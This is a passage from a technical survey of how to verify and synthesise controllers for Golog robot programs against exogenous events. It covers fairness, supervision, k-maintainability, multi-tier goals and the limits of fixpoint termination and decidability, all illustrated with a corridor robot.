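A variant of the procedure checks what can hold when a terminating program ends. It starts from the nodes where the program may stop, labels them with the desired condition together with the stopping condition, and works backwards. For example, the program (πp. requestCoffee(p))\* makes any finite number of requests, and the variant can check whether the two-place queue can be full at the end. The label starts as "the queue is full". The next round adds "one request is waiting" as an alternative, and the round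 after that adds "the queue is empty". These three cases cover every state of the queue, so further rounds add nothing, and the queue can end up full from any starting point.

### What the robot can ensure

As with the relation Do, neither "some run" nor "every run" matches the question about exogenous events if the program leaves the robot a choice. Suppose the corridor program only requires the robot to do one of its two actions each time:

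```
while True do (back | stay) endWhile
```

With one push after each action, the answers from position 3 are:

| Question | Pushes up to 1 | Pushes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does some run stay clear of the stairs for ever? | yes | yes |
| Does every run? | no | no |
| Can the robot ensure it? | yes | no |

Even when pushes can be strong, some run is safe, because there may be no pushes at all. Weak pushes can still lead to an unsafe run, because the program allows the robot to stand still while people push it along the corridor. Only the answer to the last question shows whether the robot can cope with a given corridor.

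If a program leaves the robot no choice, a property holds on every run exactly when the robot can ensure it. The coffee robot has no choice because it can select only the request at the front of the queue, so checking every run is enough.

For programs with real choices, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced GameGolog in their 2010 paper. Every open choice in a GameGolog program has an owner. In [robot δ1 | δ2], the robot chooses the branch, and the owner of a repetition decides when to stop. The owner of two concurrent programs decides which one moves next. Each choice is also an action in the history, such as left(robot) or right(robot), so the history always determines what remains of the program. With pushes of strength up to 1, the corridor becomes:

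```
while True do
    [robot back | stay] ;
    [env push(0) | push(1)]
endWhile
```

In the characteristic graph, all the actions leaving a node belong to the same agent, who controls the node. The labelling rule depends on who that is. If the robot controls the node, some edge must lead to a state where the next label holds. If the environment controls it, at least one edge must be possible, and every possible edge must lead to such a state. Starting from pos ≤ 5 at every node, the labels settle as follows:

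| What happens next | Who controls the node | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| choice between back and stay | robot | pos ≤ 5 |
| back | robot | 1 ≤ pos ≤ 5 |
| stay | robot | pos ≤ 4 |
| choice of push | environment | pos ≤ 4 |
| push(0) | environment | pos ≤ 5 |
| push(1) | environment | pos ≤ 4 |

The labels for back and stay are the safety controller's conditions, derived earlier, so the graph also contains the controller. If the designer had written [env back | stay], position 3 would no longer be safe, because the environment could make the robot stay and push it each time. Such a program might describe a robot whose motor sometimes fails to respond.

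The program lists the two pushes separately rather than having the environment freely choose a strength d. In GameGolog, choosing a value is an action that happens before the program uses the value, and it is always possible. The environment could therefore choose 50 and then have no possible push. The rule for the environment's nodes would count this dead end against the robot, so no position would be safe.

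De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if the labelling terminates, each node's label is equivalent to the property at that point in the program, in every situation. Checking the starting node's label against the initial description is then enough to verify the property. Their properties can contain nested fixpoints, and the method evaluates an inner fixpoint on the remaining program rather than on a fresh copy. This version can therefore be used to check that the robot will eventually select every request.

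### Supervision

If a program fails the check, its designer may be able to fix it by forbidding a few of its choices instead of writing a new one. *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, 2017) builds on a framework by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Christian Muise that does this for ConGolog programs. The framework's main idea comes from the control theory of discrete event systems. One program describes everything the robot might do, and another describes the acceptable behaviour. If all the robot's actions were controllable, the result would be the runs that both programs allow. Uncontrollable actions make this harder, because a supervisor can forbid the robot to stay but can't prevent someone from pushing it.

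The framework therefore requires a specification to be controllable. Whenever a series of actions begins a complete run of both the robot's program and the specification, the specification must allow every uncontrollable action that can come next in the robot's program. Suppose that in each round the robot may do back or stay, and a push of strength 0 or 1 follows. The shift can end after any round, and the specification is that the robot never reaches position 6. This specification isn't controllable. A robot at position 5 may stay there and receive a push of strength 0, so "stay at 5" begins an acceptable run. But a push of strength 1 can also come next, and the specification rules it out because it would move the robot to position 6.

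The remedy is to remove the robot's action that came before the push. As with the safety controller, it is enough to forbid staying at position 5. A supervisor is maximally permissive if it forbids only what would lead to a violation. A supervisor that sent the robot straight back to the dock would be just as safe, but it would prevent the robot from working in the corridor.

With pushes of strength up to 2, position 3 is not safe, so no supervisor can help a robot that starts there.

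Banihashemi argues that supervision makes a system easier to adapt, because when requirements change or the robot moves to another building, the designer can change the supervisor and keep the program. The dissertation extends the framework to robots that learn new facts while they run. It also covers programs too complex to supervise in full detail. For these, the designer first finds a supervisor for a simplified, high-level model of the behaviour and then refines each high-level action separately, which can be done step by step during the run.

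### Synthesis for first-order programs

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) combines the graph, the game and the principle of supervision in an automatic method, implemented in *Vergo*. The method takes a Golog program, a division of the actions into the robot's and the environment's, and a temporal goal in LTLf, a logic with "always", "eventually" and "until" for finite runs. *Strategy Synthesis for First-Order Agent Programs over Finite Traces* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2025), a short summary of the work, describes the environment as a source of exogenous events.

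The output is a policy that resolves the program's open choices. At each point the policy gives a set of allowed actions, and the environment selects which one happens. The set must include every environment action possible at that point, so the policy can never block an event. The environment can keep selecting its own actions, so any number of events can occur before the robot acts, whereas Step allows only one.

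Hofmann and Claßen consider only runs in which the environment eventually stops acting. The policy must ensure that every point in such a run is eventually followed by one where the program may end and the robot has nothing more to do.

The method builds a finite game and solves it. Each state of the game records the class of initial worlds the robot may be in, the effects of the actions so far, the current node of the characteristic graph, and what the temporal goal still requires. If the goal is "eventually φ", for example, that requirement remains until φ holds. A run succeeds if it ends where the program may stop and no requirements remain.

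The game stays finite only under three restrictions on the logic, the action theory and the program. Hofmann and Claßen prove that, under these restrictions, their algorithm always terminates and finds a policy if there is one, but the fixpoint procedures may never terminate. The same game can also be used to answer a simpler question, whether every run of the program meets the goal.

The method was tested on two robots. One collects dirty dishes from several rooms while the environment can put used dishes anywhere. Its goal is to reach a point after which no dirty dishes are left. The other moves boxes between two shelves, and the environment may make it drop a box. Dropping a box breaks every fragile object in it unless the robot has added bubble wrap. The goal is to get the contents of one box to the other shelf unbroken.

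| Problem | States in the game | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 2.6 |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 155 |
| 2 rooms, 1 dish | 109 | 69 |
| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 1,886 |
| 2 rooms, 2 dishes | – | over 7,200 |
| 1 box | 162 | 11.8 |
| 2 boxes | 7,584 | 13,329 |
| 3 boxes | – | over 14,400 |

These problems are harder than they look from the small numbers, because a box may contain any number of objects and the initial description doesn't specify which of them are fragile. Still, a household robot would have to handle more than two dishes in one room. Hofmann and Claßen attribute part of the growth to the program considering the boxes in every possible order, although the order makes no difference.

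A policy in their sense may also need information the robot lacks, because it is a function of the actual world as well as of the history and the remaining program. In the warehouse, a policy may leave out the bubble wrap in exactly those worlds where nothing in the box is fragile, even if the robot can't look inside. Such a policy is not epistemically feasible, but here the robot can add the wrap every time instead.

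Hofmann's thesis uses synthesis to handle requirements that the programmer would rather leave out of the program. One of its robots has a camera that needs time to start up before the robot can grasp anything. Another has an arm that swings around while it calibrates, so the robot must calibrate it before driving up to a table. The programmer writes only the abstract task, and the synthesised controller adds the steps for the camera or the arm at the right times. Hofmann also developed a faster method that makes simplifying assumptions and searches for one suitable schedule.

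*Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, returns to labelling with formulas. It avoids the restrictions on the logic but no longer guarantees termination. Its programs contain only the robot's actions, and the environment chooses a reaction to each one. In the paper's example, a robot delivers coffee to offices behind locked doors. It can press a button to open a door, but the environment decides which door opens.

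The graph is built from the program alone, before anything is known about the world, and its size grows linearly with the length of the program. The values of variables such as the chosen office are stored separately, so even infinitely many possible offices add no nodes. The labelling starts from the places where the program may stop. Each round adds the states where the robot has an action after which every reaction leads to a state already included. The printed formula for this step connects an edge's guard to the rest by an implication, but the guard has to be a conjunct, like Poss for the robot's actions in Step.

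If the labelling terminates, the starting node's label is true at the start exactly when the robot can force the program to a successful end. The environment can also have its own program. In the coffee example, this program opens a door only in response to the button and can't keep opening the same door forever. The designer can then specify what the environment may do separately from the robot's instructions, whereas Hofmann and Claßen use one program for both.

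De Giacomo and colleagues criticise that earlier method for scaling badly and claim that theirs can handle substantially more complex domains. But they report no experiments, so there are no results to compare with the running times in the table.

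## What can be promised if the disturbances never stop?

A guarantee against every possible series of events may hold from very few states. Even with weak pushes, the corridor robot can guarantee docking only from positions 0 and 1. From anywhere else, the designer can only make a weaker promise that depends on an assumption about the events. The assumption might be that quiet moments keep recurring, or that the robot sometimes gets several undisturbed steps in a row. A controller can also have several goals of increasing difficulty and aim for the harder ones only when events turn out well.

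### An agent that keeps asking

A fairness assumption rules out runs in which the environment withholds some outcome for ever. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this in their 2010 paper with an agent that runs the program

```
while ¬Accepted do (request | sleep)
```

The agent could be a child who wants candy from her mother, or a client process that needs a resource from a server. The environment answers requests:

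```
while True do ( Requested? ; (accept | reject) )
```

A request makes Requested true and Accepted false. Either answer makes Requested false again, and accept also makes Accepted true. The agent cannot ensure that it ever succeeds, because the environment may reject every request. Strong fairness excludes such runs:

```
□◇Requested  ⊃  □◇Accepted
```

□ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇ means "infinitely often". The formula means that if requests keep recurring, so do acceptances. It is trivially true if the agent only sleeps, but then the agent gets nothing.

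The paper compares three versions of the environment's program:

| How the environment answers a request | Is every run fair? | Can the agent ensure acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts or rejects freely | no | no |
| It always accepts after a rejection | yes | yes |
| It always accepts after a rejection, unless it is insensitive | only if it is not insensitive | only if it is not insensitive |

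In the last version, the initial description leaves open whether the environment is insensitive, and no action changes this. The theory therefore proves that the agent's success depends on this fact, but not whether the agent can succeed.

An environment that always accepts after a rejection meets a stronger condition than fairness, since two requests are then enough to get an acceptance. Fairness alone does not limit the number of consecutive rejections, so a run with a million rejections before each acceptance is still fair.

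The results also require the environment to answer every request eventually. In the paper's program for the whole system, the environment chooses who acts next, so it could give every turn to the agent and never answer a request. A footnote mentions an earlier account of such problems in which the environment's program has priority over the agent's. With that priority, the environment must answer each request before the agent can act again, and the results in the table hold.

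### Docking when quiet moments recur

A designer can restrict the environment's program, as in this example, or build fairness into the fixpoint. For the corridor robot, the assumption is that if the robot takes the same action in the same state again and again without end, every event that is possible at that point also follows it again and again. The robot then needs an action after which no event ruins its chances and at least one event brings the goal closer:

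```
Some(φ)         =  ⋁B ∃y ( Poss(B(y))  ∧  R[φ, B(y)] )
FairStep(Y, X)  =  ⋁A ∃x ( Poss(A(x))  ∧  R[ Every(Y) ∧ Some(X), A(x) ] )
FairReach       =  νY. μX. ( Goal  ∨  ( ¬Bad ∧ FairStep(Y, X) ) )
```

The sign ν stands for the greatest fixpoint and μ for the least. Y describes the states from which the robot still has a chance, and X grows outwards from the goal, as in the reaching loop. The computation starts with ¬Bad for Y and runs the loop for X until it stops. The result becomes the new Y, and the loop starts again from the goal. The computation ends when Y no longer changes.

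With at most one push(1) per action, Y begins as pos ≤ 5 and the inner loop gives

```
X0 = {0}    X1 = {0, 1}    X2 = {0, 1, 2}    …    X5 = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
```

The third round adds position 3. From there the robot moves back to 2, and then it either stays at 2, which is progress, or someone pushes it to 3 again, which leaves it no worse off. The inner loop returns pos ≤ 5, the same as Y, so the computation ends. Under fairness, the robot can dock from any position from 0 to 5.

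The controller only has to head back toward the dock after each push. Each step brings the robot one place closer, unless a push follows and returns it to where it was. From position 5, four steps without a push take it to position 1, and the next step takes it into the dock. These four steps need not be consecutive, so the robot will reach the dock as long as steps without a push keep occurring.

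In general, the method works when there are finitely many states. A run that never reaches the goal would visit some states infinitely often. Let s be one of these states with the lowest round number. The robot always takes the same action in s, so by fairness the event that leads from s to a lower round number also happens there infinitely often. The run would then visit some state with a lower number infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of s.

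The argument fails when there are infinitely many states. In an endless corridor with no stairs and pushes of strength up to 2, the fixpoint contains every position. But if every push has strength 2, the robot ends each round one place further from the dock. It never visits the same position twice, so the fairness assumption does not exclude this run.

With the stairs back in place, pushes of strength up to 2 reduce Y round by round to positions 0 and 1, as in the safety loop, because the robot may fall before a quiet moment comes. Fairness never enlarges the set of safe states, because a fall takes only finitely many events and any finite series of events can begin a fair run. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) explains this with a hostile and a friendly player who take turns in control. Once the hostile player has control, it can violate a maintenance goal if that is possible, even though the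 friendly player may take over later.

If the fairness assumption is false, the robot may never dock, but it still doesn't fall, because Every(Y) covers all events, fair or not. The robot can't detect that the assumption is false, since no finite number of pushes contradicts it. For the same reason, fairness doesn't guarantee docking by any deadline.

Hofmann and Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops acting. In the corridor, this is stronger than assuming that quiet moments recur, because it implies that they do. If their assumption is false, their policy may run forever without any guarantee.

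### Rules that bring the robot back

A robot that reaches its goal may not stay there, because the next event can undo its work. In *Relating Theories of Actions and Reactive Control*, Baral and Tran ask when a set of simple rules brings the robot back. Their control modules are sets of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this action", and the robot rechecks the conditions after every action.

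The closure is the set of states reachable from the initial states by any sequence of the module's actions and exogenous events. A module is correct if, from every state in the closure, it brings the robot to the goal as long as no further event interferes. If an event throws the robot off course, the robot is still in the closure, so a correct module can still bring it to the goal once the events stop.

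Baral and Tran also give a condition for checking each rule separately. In every state where the rule applies, its action must be the first action of a minimum-cost plan for reaching the goal. The remaining cost then falls with each undisturbed action, so the rules alone cannot make the robot loop. Requiring only that each rule begin some plan that reaches the goal would allow loops. In a ring-shaped corridor, for example, one rule could send the robot clockwise to the elevator, and the rule for the next position could send it anticlockwise. Either plan would reach the elevator if followed to the end, but the robot would move back and forth between the two positions forever.

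Checking rules separately is useful because a designer often learns a rule in isolation. It also lets the designer extend a module to new states without changing the existing rules.

The same condition leads to a method for constructing modules. A planner finds an optimal plan from a starting state, and the plan's first action becomes the rule for that state. The method repeats this for each state that the action or an event can lead to, until every state in the closure has a rule. The closure is a least fixpoint, like the set that the reaching loop computes, but it grows forwards from the initial states instead of backwards from the goal.

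In the corridor example, the goal is the dock and the action in every rule is to go back. This module is correct under the definition even if pushes of strength 2 are possible. The robot may then fall down the stairs, but the corridor's axioms let it climb up again. If a fallen robot could not move, no module would be correct from any position outside the dock, because the closure allows any number of pushes and would therefore contain position 6, from which there would be no plan to get to the dock.

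### Is recovery enough?

Erik Sandewall raised this problem in 1998, in the paper's open review for an electronic journal. The paper claimed that a robot can only try to restore a maintenance goal after an event has made it false. Sandewall replied that many applications need a controller that keeps the system in acceptable states at all times. This is possible if there are several acceptable states and the controller acts before anything has gone wrong, keeping the system a safe distance from the unacceptable ones. He asked whether one could always reduce his case to the paper's by defining the goal as only the states at a safe distance.

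Baral and Tran agreed that their notion was weaker, but they considered the stronger one too demanding because often no control module would satisfy it. As a middle ground, they suggested allowing at most m exogenous events between consecutive robot actions. If G is the set of acceptable states, Core(G, m) contains the states from which any m events still lead to a state in G. The robot must never leave G, and each of its actions must take it into Core(G, m).

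In the corridor with pushes of strength up to 1, G is pos ≤ 5 and Core(G, 1) is pos ≤ 4, which is the same as Every(pos ≤ 5). The middle ground is therefore the safety condition that the safety loop checks. Their reply also requires that some series of m + 1 events lead out of G. Taken literally, this clause would leave only position 4 in the core and exclude the dock, so it must be dropped.

The safety loop returns exactly the positions that are far enough from the stairs, which also answers Sandewall's question about a safe distance. These positions include the robot's starting position if pushes have strength up to 1, but not if they have strength up to 2. Sandewall's demand is therefore reasonable in the first case, and the authors' worry about missing controllers is justified in the second.

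An anonymous referee objected that control theorists had long studied such problems and that Baral and Tran's criterion was a known form of stability. Baral and Tran explained the difference in their revised paper. In a stable system, every run reaches an acceptable state after finitely many steps and keeps returning to such states, whatever events occur. Their criterion requires this only if the events leave the robot enough time.

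Later work distinguishes reactive from proactive maintenance goals. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a robot with a reactive goal, which refuels when its fuel drops below a certain level. With a proactive goal, the robot would prevent the fuel from dropping that far.

### Recovery within k steps

Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000), in *Maintainability*, argued that stability is too strong a requirement for maintenance goals. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest account. One of its examples is a customer service department that has to keep its inbox empty. New requests arrive, so the department can't keep the inbox empty at all times, and if they arrive fast enough, it can't guarantee that the inbox will ever be empty again. But if it works through the requests whenever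 it can, it is reasonable to say that it maintains an empty inbox.

Let K be a controller that assigns actions to states, and let E be the set of goal states. K k-maintains E if, from every state in the closure, following K without interference leads to a state in E within k steps. To write this in temporal logic, the designer needs a fluent that records interference. The condition then becomes "always, within k steps, either an event has interfered or E holds". Without such a fluent, a run does not show whether the agent or an exogenous event caused each change, and a formula cannot distinguish an agent that tries and fails from one that does nothing.

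The worked example has two buffers with room for three objects each. New objects can arrive in the first buffer at any time. The agent can move an object between the buffers in either direction, and can process an object in the second buffer, which removes it. The goal is to keep the first buffer empty. No controller can guarantee this, because objects can arrive as fast as the agent moves them. But six steps without new arrivals are always enough to empty it. If both buffers are full, the agent processes the three objects in the second buffer and then moves the other three across. Emptying both buffers takes up to nine steps.

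In the corridor, suppose the gate at the top of the stairs is closed, so no push can take the robot past position 5. If the robot always goes back toward the dock, it 5-maintains the dock, however strong and frequent the pushes are. The promise applies only if the robot gets five undisturbed steps in a row. If someone pushes it with strength 1 after every second step, it never gets five in a row, so 5-maintainability does not imply that it docks. It still does, because it gains one place every two steps.

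*A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies* (Baral and Eiter, 2004) showed how to find such a controller or show that none exists. The 2008 version of the algorithm gives each state a lower bound on the number of undisturbed steps the agent needs to reach E. The bound starts at 0 for goal states and 1 for all others. If even the best action from a state leads to a state with bound n, the algorithm raises the first state's bound to n + 1. A state is lost if its bound exceeds k or if some event can lead from it to a lost state. If no starting state is lost at the end, the controller always takes the action that leads to the lowest bound.

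With the gate closed and k = 5, the bounds for positions 0 to 5 settle at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With k = 4, position 5 is lost. Every other position outside the dock is also lost, because pushes can take the robot from any of them to 5.

The running time is proportional to k times the size of the system's description. Baral and colleagues say that a general method for temporal goals would take time exponential in k. But their own method needs a finite system with every state listed. If fluents describe the states instead, the problem is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The problem is this hard even if k is 1, every action has one possible outcome and there is only one exogenous event.

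They also give a faster algorithm for finding a controller when k can be any finite number, but as printed it can give wrong results. It first collects all states from which the agent can reach E if left alone. It then removes each state where an event leads out of the collection, or where every action might lead out of it. Suppose a robot can move between two rooms, and its only route to the charger crosses a landing where someone may push it down stairs it can't climb back up. The algorithm removes the landing but keeps both rooms because the robot can still move between them, even though it has no safe route to the charger. The slower algorithm, with k set to the number of states, handles this case correctly.

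Saribatur, Baral and Eiter use the same idea in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* to check existing policies that plan several actions ahead. They check whether a policy can still maintain its goal even if events force the agent to stop partway and revise its plan, provided the agent gets a respite from those events.

If the respite from disturbances never comes, k-maintainability guarantees only that the robot stays somewhere in the closure. The department in the first example may count as maintaining an empty inbox even if its inbox is never empty. A promise of recovery therefore suits problems the robot can deal with later, such as a backlog or a dirty floor, but not a fall that breaks the robot.

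### Harder goals when events allow them

Fairness and recovery each concern a single goal. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) lets the designer give a list of goals, each harder than the one before, so that every run that achieves a goal also achieves all the easier ones. At any moment, a goal is enforceable if the agent can achieve it whatever the environment does, pending if the agent can achieve it only with the environment's cooperation, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

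Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. It can move freely between four offices, but the way to the labs leads through gates that the building manager may close at any time. The robot starts in Office A with the gates open and has three goals:

1. Clean Office D.
2. Clean Office D and Lab II.
3. Clean Lab II and then Office D.

At the start, only the first goal is enforceable. The third would require the robot to go through the gates before it has cleaned Office D, and the manager might lock it in. So the robot goes through the offices to Office D and cleans it, which rules out the third goal but keeps the second pending. If the gates are still open then, the second goal becomes enforceable, and the robot cleans Lab II.

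An adaptive strategy makes this kind of choice after every event. It enforces the hardest goal currently enforceable. Among the actions that do so, it picks one that keeps open the hardest further goal it can. Pursuing one goal as well as possible isn't enough. A robot that aimed only for the first goal might stop in Office D when the gates were open, and one that aimed only for the second might go to the lab first and get locked in.

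The method finds the right actions with a fixpoint similar to the one for fairness. For each such action, at least one reaction of the environment must bring the agent closer to the harder goal, and every reaction must leave the easier goal enforceable. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the size of the goals, as it is for a single goal, but only quadratic in the number of goals.

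In the corridor with pushes of strength up to 1, the easier goal would be to stay off the stairs, and the harder one would be to dock as well. From position 4, the easier goal is enforceable and the harder one is pending. The robot could stay where it is without risking a fall, but moving back is just as safe and may let it dock. If no push occurs after any of its steps back to position 1, docking becomes enforceable.

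The published method does not cover this example directly, because its goals apply to finite runs and the strategy decides when a run ends. A corridor robot could satisfy the goal "stay off the stairs" by ending the run immediately, even though people would keep pushing it. The designer would have to make docking a condition for ending the run, or use a method for infinite runs.

If the environment blocks the harder goals, the robot still achieves the enforceable one. De Giacomo and colleagues also prove that an adaptive strategy always exists, even if no goal on the list is enforceable. In that case the strategy keeps a goal pending for as long as it can, but the robot may achieve none of them.

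## When does the computation end, and what if it does not?

All the loops for the corridor stopped within six rounds, but the method does not guarantee termination. The approximants may keep changing forever. They may also stop changing without the verifier being able to prove it, and in some theories the robot can reach its goal from a state that no approximant includes after any finite number of rounds.

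### Approximants that never settle

One example is the track of De Giacomo and Lespérance, where the environment decides whether a move forward covers one place or two. The robot starts at position 0. A move back takes it exactly one place and is possible only above position 0. The track has no end. If the goal is position 3, the reaching loop gives:

```
X0 = {3}
X1 = {3, 4}
X2 = {2, 3, 4, 5}
X3 = {1, 2, …, 6}
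X4 = {0, 1, …, 7}
X5 = {0, 1, …, 8}
…
```

Position 4 enters the set because the robot can step back from it to 3. Position 2 enters a round later, because a forward move from there ends at 3 or 4, which are both already in the set. From X4 onwards, each round adds one more position at the far end, from which the robot needs one more step to walk back. No two consecutive approximants are equivalent. They grow towards the whole track, which the formula True describes, but the loop never produces True because it only compares one round with the next.

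For a robot that starts at 0, however, four rounds are enough. X4 contains 0, so the robot can guarantee reaching position 3 within four moves. De Giacomo and Lespérance give a program that is guaranteed to reach any destination ahead of the robot. The robot moves forward until it is at or past the destination, then steps back once if it has overshot.

A wall at position 6 makes the loop stop. If the wall stops any forward move that would pass it, X3 is {1, …, 6}, X4 is {0, …, 6}, and X5 is the same as X4. The designer can also leave the track as it is and require the robot to reach position 3 without going past 6. The loop then computes Goal ∨ (¬Bad ∧ Step(X)), as for docking without a fall, and its sets contain only positions from 0 to 6.

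In both cases the computation can add only finitely many states, and each round before the last must add at least one, so it must end. The corridor has infinitely many positions, but its safety loop also had to stop, because it starts from the six positions 0 to 5 and can only remove positions from that set.

### Equivalences that the verifier cannot prove

The wall helps only if the stopping test accounts for it. Suppose the axioms still describe a step back from position 7 to 6, although the robot can never be at 7. The approximant then adds position 7 in the fourth round, position 8 in the fifth, and so on. From the fourth round on, the approximants agree about every position the robot can occupy, but they keep changing for positions it can't, so the test never succeeds. Adding pos ≤ 6 to the test as an assumption fixes this. Regressing pos ≤ 6 once through each action proves that it is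 an invariant.

A theorem prover may also fail to prove an equivalence that holds. In pure first-order logic, a complete prover eventually proves two formulas equivalent if they are, but it may search forever if they aren't. The loop can therefore get stuck on an early pair of formulas that aren't equivalent and never reach the later pair that would end it. If the theory includes whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, no prover is complete, so some equivalences are true but unprovable.

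A time limit on the prover keeps the loop from getting stuck. If the prover has no answer when the time is up, the verifier treats the formulas as different and computes another round. This can't produce a wrong result, because applying another round to a fixpoint returns the same fixpoint. But the formulas get longer with every round, so an equivalence the prover missed may be harder to prove the next time.

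### Goals beyond every finite round

De Giacomo and Lespérance also describe a track on which a forward move can take the robot any positive number of places. With position 3 as the goal again, the rounds are {3}, {3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and so on, and they only ever add positions from which the robot can walk back to 3.

But the robot can also reach the goal from position 2. A forward move takes it to position 3 or beyond, and it then walks back one place at a time. No finite round includes position 2, because the previous round would have to contain every position from 3 upwards, and each round contains only finitely many positions. The same is true of positions 1 and 0. A robot that starts at 0 always reaches the goal after at most three forward moves and a walk back, but the number of steps cannot be known in advance.

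The least fixpoint does include position 0, because any solution of the equation contains every position from 3 upwards, and therefore also 2, 1 and 0. To reach the same set by rounds, one has to combine all the finite rounds and then continue:

```
Xω    =  X0 ∨ X1 ∨ X2 ∨ …   ≡   pos ≥ 3
Xω+1  ≡  pos ≥ 2
Xω+2  ≡  pos ≥ 1
Xω+3  ≡  pos ≥ 0
```

Here ω, the first infinite ordinal, numbers the round after all the finitely numbered ones. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) numbers approximants with ordinals in one of its proofs. However, a program that computes one round after another never reaches Xω.

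A person can still prove the result using a pair of numbers, the robot's distance short of position 3 and its distance beyond it. A forward move from below 3 lowers the first number, although it may raise the second to any value. A step back from above 3 leaves the first number at 0 and lowers the second. Comparing the first number before the second, each move lowers the pair. This cannot continue forever, so the robot must reach position 3.

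This failure cannot occur if the environment can react to each action in only finitely many ways. Each reaction then leads to a state with a finite round number. Since there are finitely many of these numbers, one is the largest, and the earlier state joins one round after it. The corridor meets this condition because a push has one of finitely many strengths, from 0 to m.

For safety, the robot's own choices cause the problem. Suppose a robot can pick a battery of any size, then uses one unit of charge per round, and must never run out. It can survive any given number of rounds by picking a large enough battery, so no approximant excludes the state before the choice, even though that state is unsafe because every battery eventually runs out.

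### What an unfinished run proves

In the reaching loop, each approximant is a sufficient condition for reaching the goal. In the safety loop, each approximant is a necessary condition for staying safe. If the verifier knows the starting state, it can therefore draw these conclusions from any round, whether or not the loop ever stops:

| | The start satisfies Xi | The start does not satisfy Xi |
|---|---|---|
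| Reaching loop | The robot can guarantee the goal within i rounds | The robot cannot guarantee the goal within i rounds, but may manage it later |
| Safety loop | The robot can stay safe for i rounds, but perhaps not for ever | The robot cannot stay safe |

An early round can prove that the robot can reach a goal or that it can't stay safe. With strong pushes, the third round of the safety loop shows that the corridor robot can't stay safe from position 3, two rounds before the loop stops. Without a fixpoint, no number of rounds can prove that the robot can stay safe forever or that it can't guarantee reaching the goal. But the designer may only need a guarantee for a limited number of rounds. If someone parks the robot in the dock after a shift of 500 rounds, X500 is the right formula to check.

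If the initial description is incomplete, the reaching loop succeeds as soon as the description entails Xi. The safety loop can report a failure as soon as the description does not entail Xi, because the description then allows at least one starting state from which the robot cannot guarantee safety.

### Why no method works for every theory

*Verification of Golog Programs over Description Logic Actions* (Zarrieß, 2018) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of the behaviour of arbitrary programs. A verifier can then either use a sound method that may not terminate, like the loops above, or accept only a restricted class of theories and programs.

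Verification is decidable only under severe restrictions. In *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, Zarrieß and Claßen (2016) show that it is undecidable even for programs with a fixed, finite list of actions and formulas with at most two variables. They prove this by writing a two-counter machine as a Golog program. Such a machine can add one to either counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts.

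In the action theory, the numbers are an endless chain of objects, and Adj(y, x) means that x comes directly after y. A fluent C0 is true of exactly one object, whose distance from the start of the chain is the value of the first counter. The action that adds one moves this mark along the chain:

```
after Inc0,  C0(x) is true   ≡   ∃y ( C0(y) ∧ Adj(y, x) ) was true before
```

A second fluent does the same for the other counter. If a verifier could always decide whether some run of the program reaches a halting instruction, it would solve the halting problem.

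A robot can act as a two-counter machine if its floor has walls on two adjacent sides and extends forever in the other directions. The robot's two coordinates are the counters. Each step adds one to a counter or subtracts one from it, and the robot tests a counter for zero by checking whether it is touching the matching wall.

### Finite and bounded theories

If a theory has finitely many states, the loops always stop. But n true-or-false fluents allow 2ⁿ states, so the number of rounds can be exponential in the length of the description.

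De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi extend decidability to theories with infinitely many objects. An action theory is bounded by b if, in every situation reachable through possible actions, each fluent is true of fewer than b objects or combinations of objects. Their example is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock. New items can arrive at the dock whenever it is empty, and the robot stores them or ships them out. Infinitely many items may pass through, but at most k + 1 are inside at once.

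Verification can then ignore which particular items are present. A warehouse with item 17 on the first shelf and nothing else is in the same state as one with item 902 there, as long as neither the axioms nor the property names these items. The method builds a finite graph of such states:

1. It starts with the initial state.
2. It applies every possible action to the objects that are present, along with a few stand-ins for objects that aren't. It needs only as many stand-ins as an action has parameters.
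3. It compares each result with the states already in the graph. If one of them differs only in the names of newly arrived objects, the method draws an arrow to that state. Otherwise it adds a new state.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this construction ends. If at most b′ objects can appear in the fluents or the axioms at one time and no action has more than N parameters, the whole graph uses at most 2b′ + N objects, which can form only finitely many states. A fixpoint computation on the graph gives the answer. The construction assumes complete information about the initial situation, but they also extend the result to incomplete descriptions. The problem is EXPTIME-complete.

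The property language has operators for "after some action" and "after every action", as well as least and greatest fixpoints. With a fluent that records whose turn it is, the designer can combine these into the one-step guarantee, so the result also covers the game against the environment. The language can track an object only while some fluent is true of it. It can express that every item in the warehouse can eventually leave, but not that an item can come back after leaving, because nothing in the theory identifies the item once it has left.

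The paper suggests several ways to make a theory bounded. The designer can block any action that would exceed the bound, as a phone won't take a photo when its memory is full. If the robot can guarantee a result with fewer choices, it can also do so with more, so blocking its own actions is harmless. Blocking exogenous events is risky. If lorries unload at the warehouse even when the dock is full, a proof that assumes they don't doesn't apply to that warehouse. The designer can also have the theory drop facts after a fixed number of actions unless something renews them. This suits a model of what a robot remembers, but not a model of the warehouse itself, where a box still exists after the robot forgets where it saw it.

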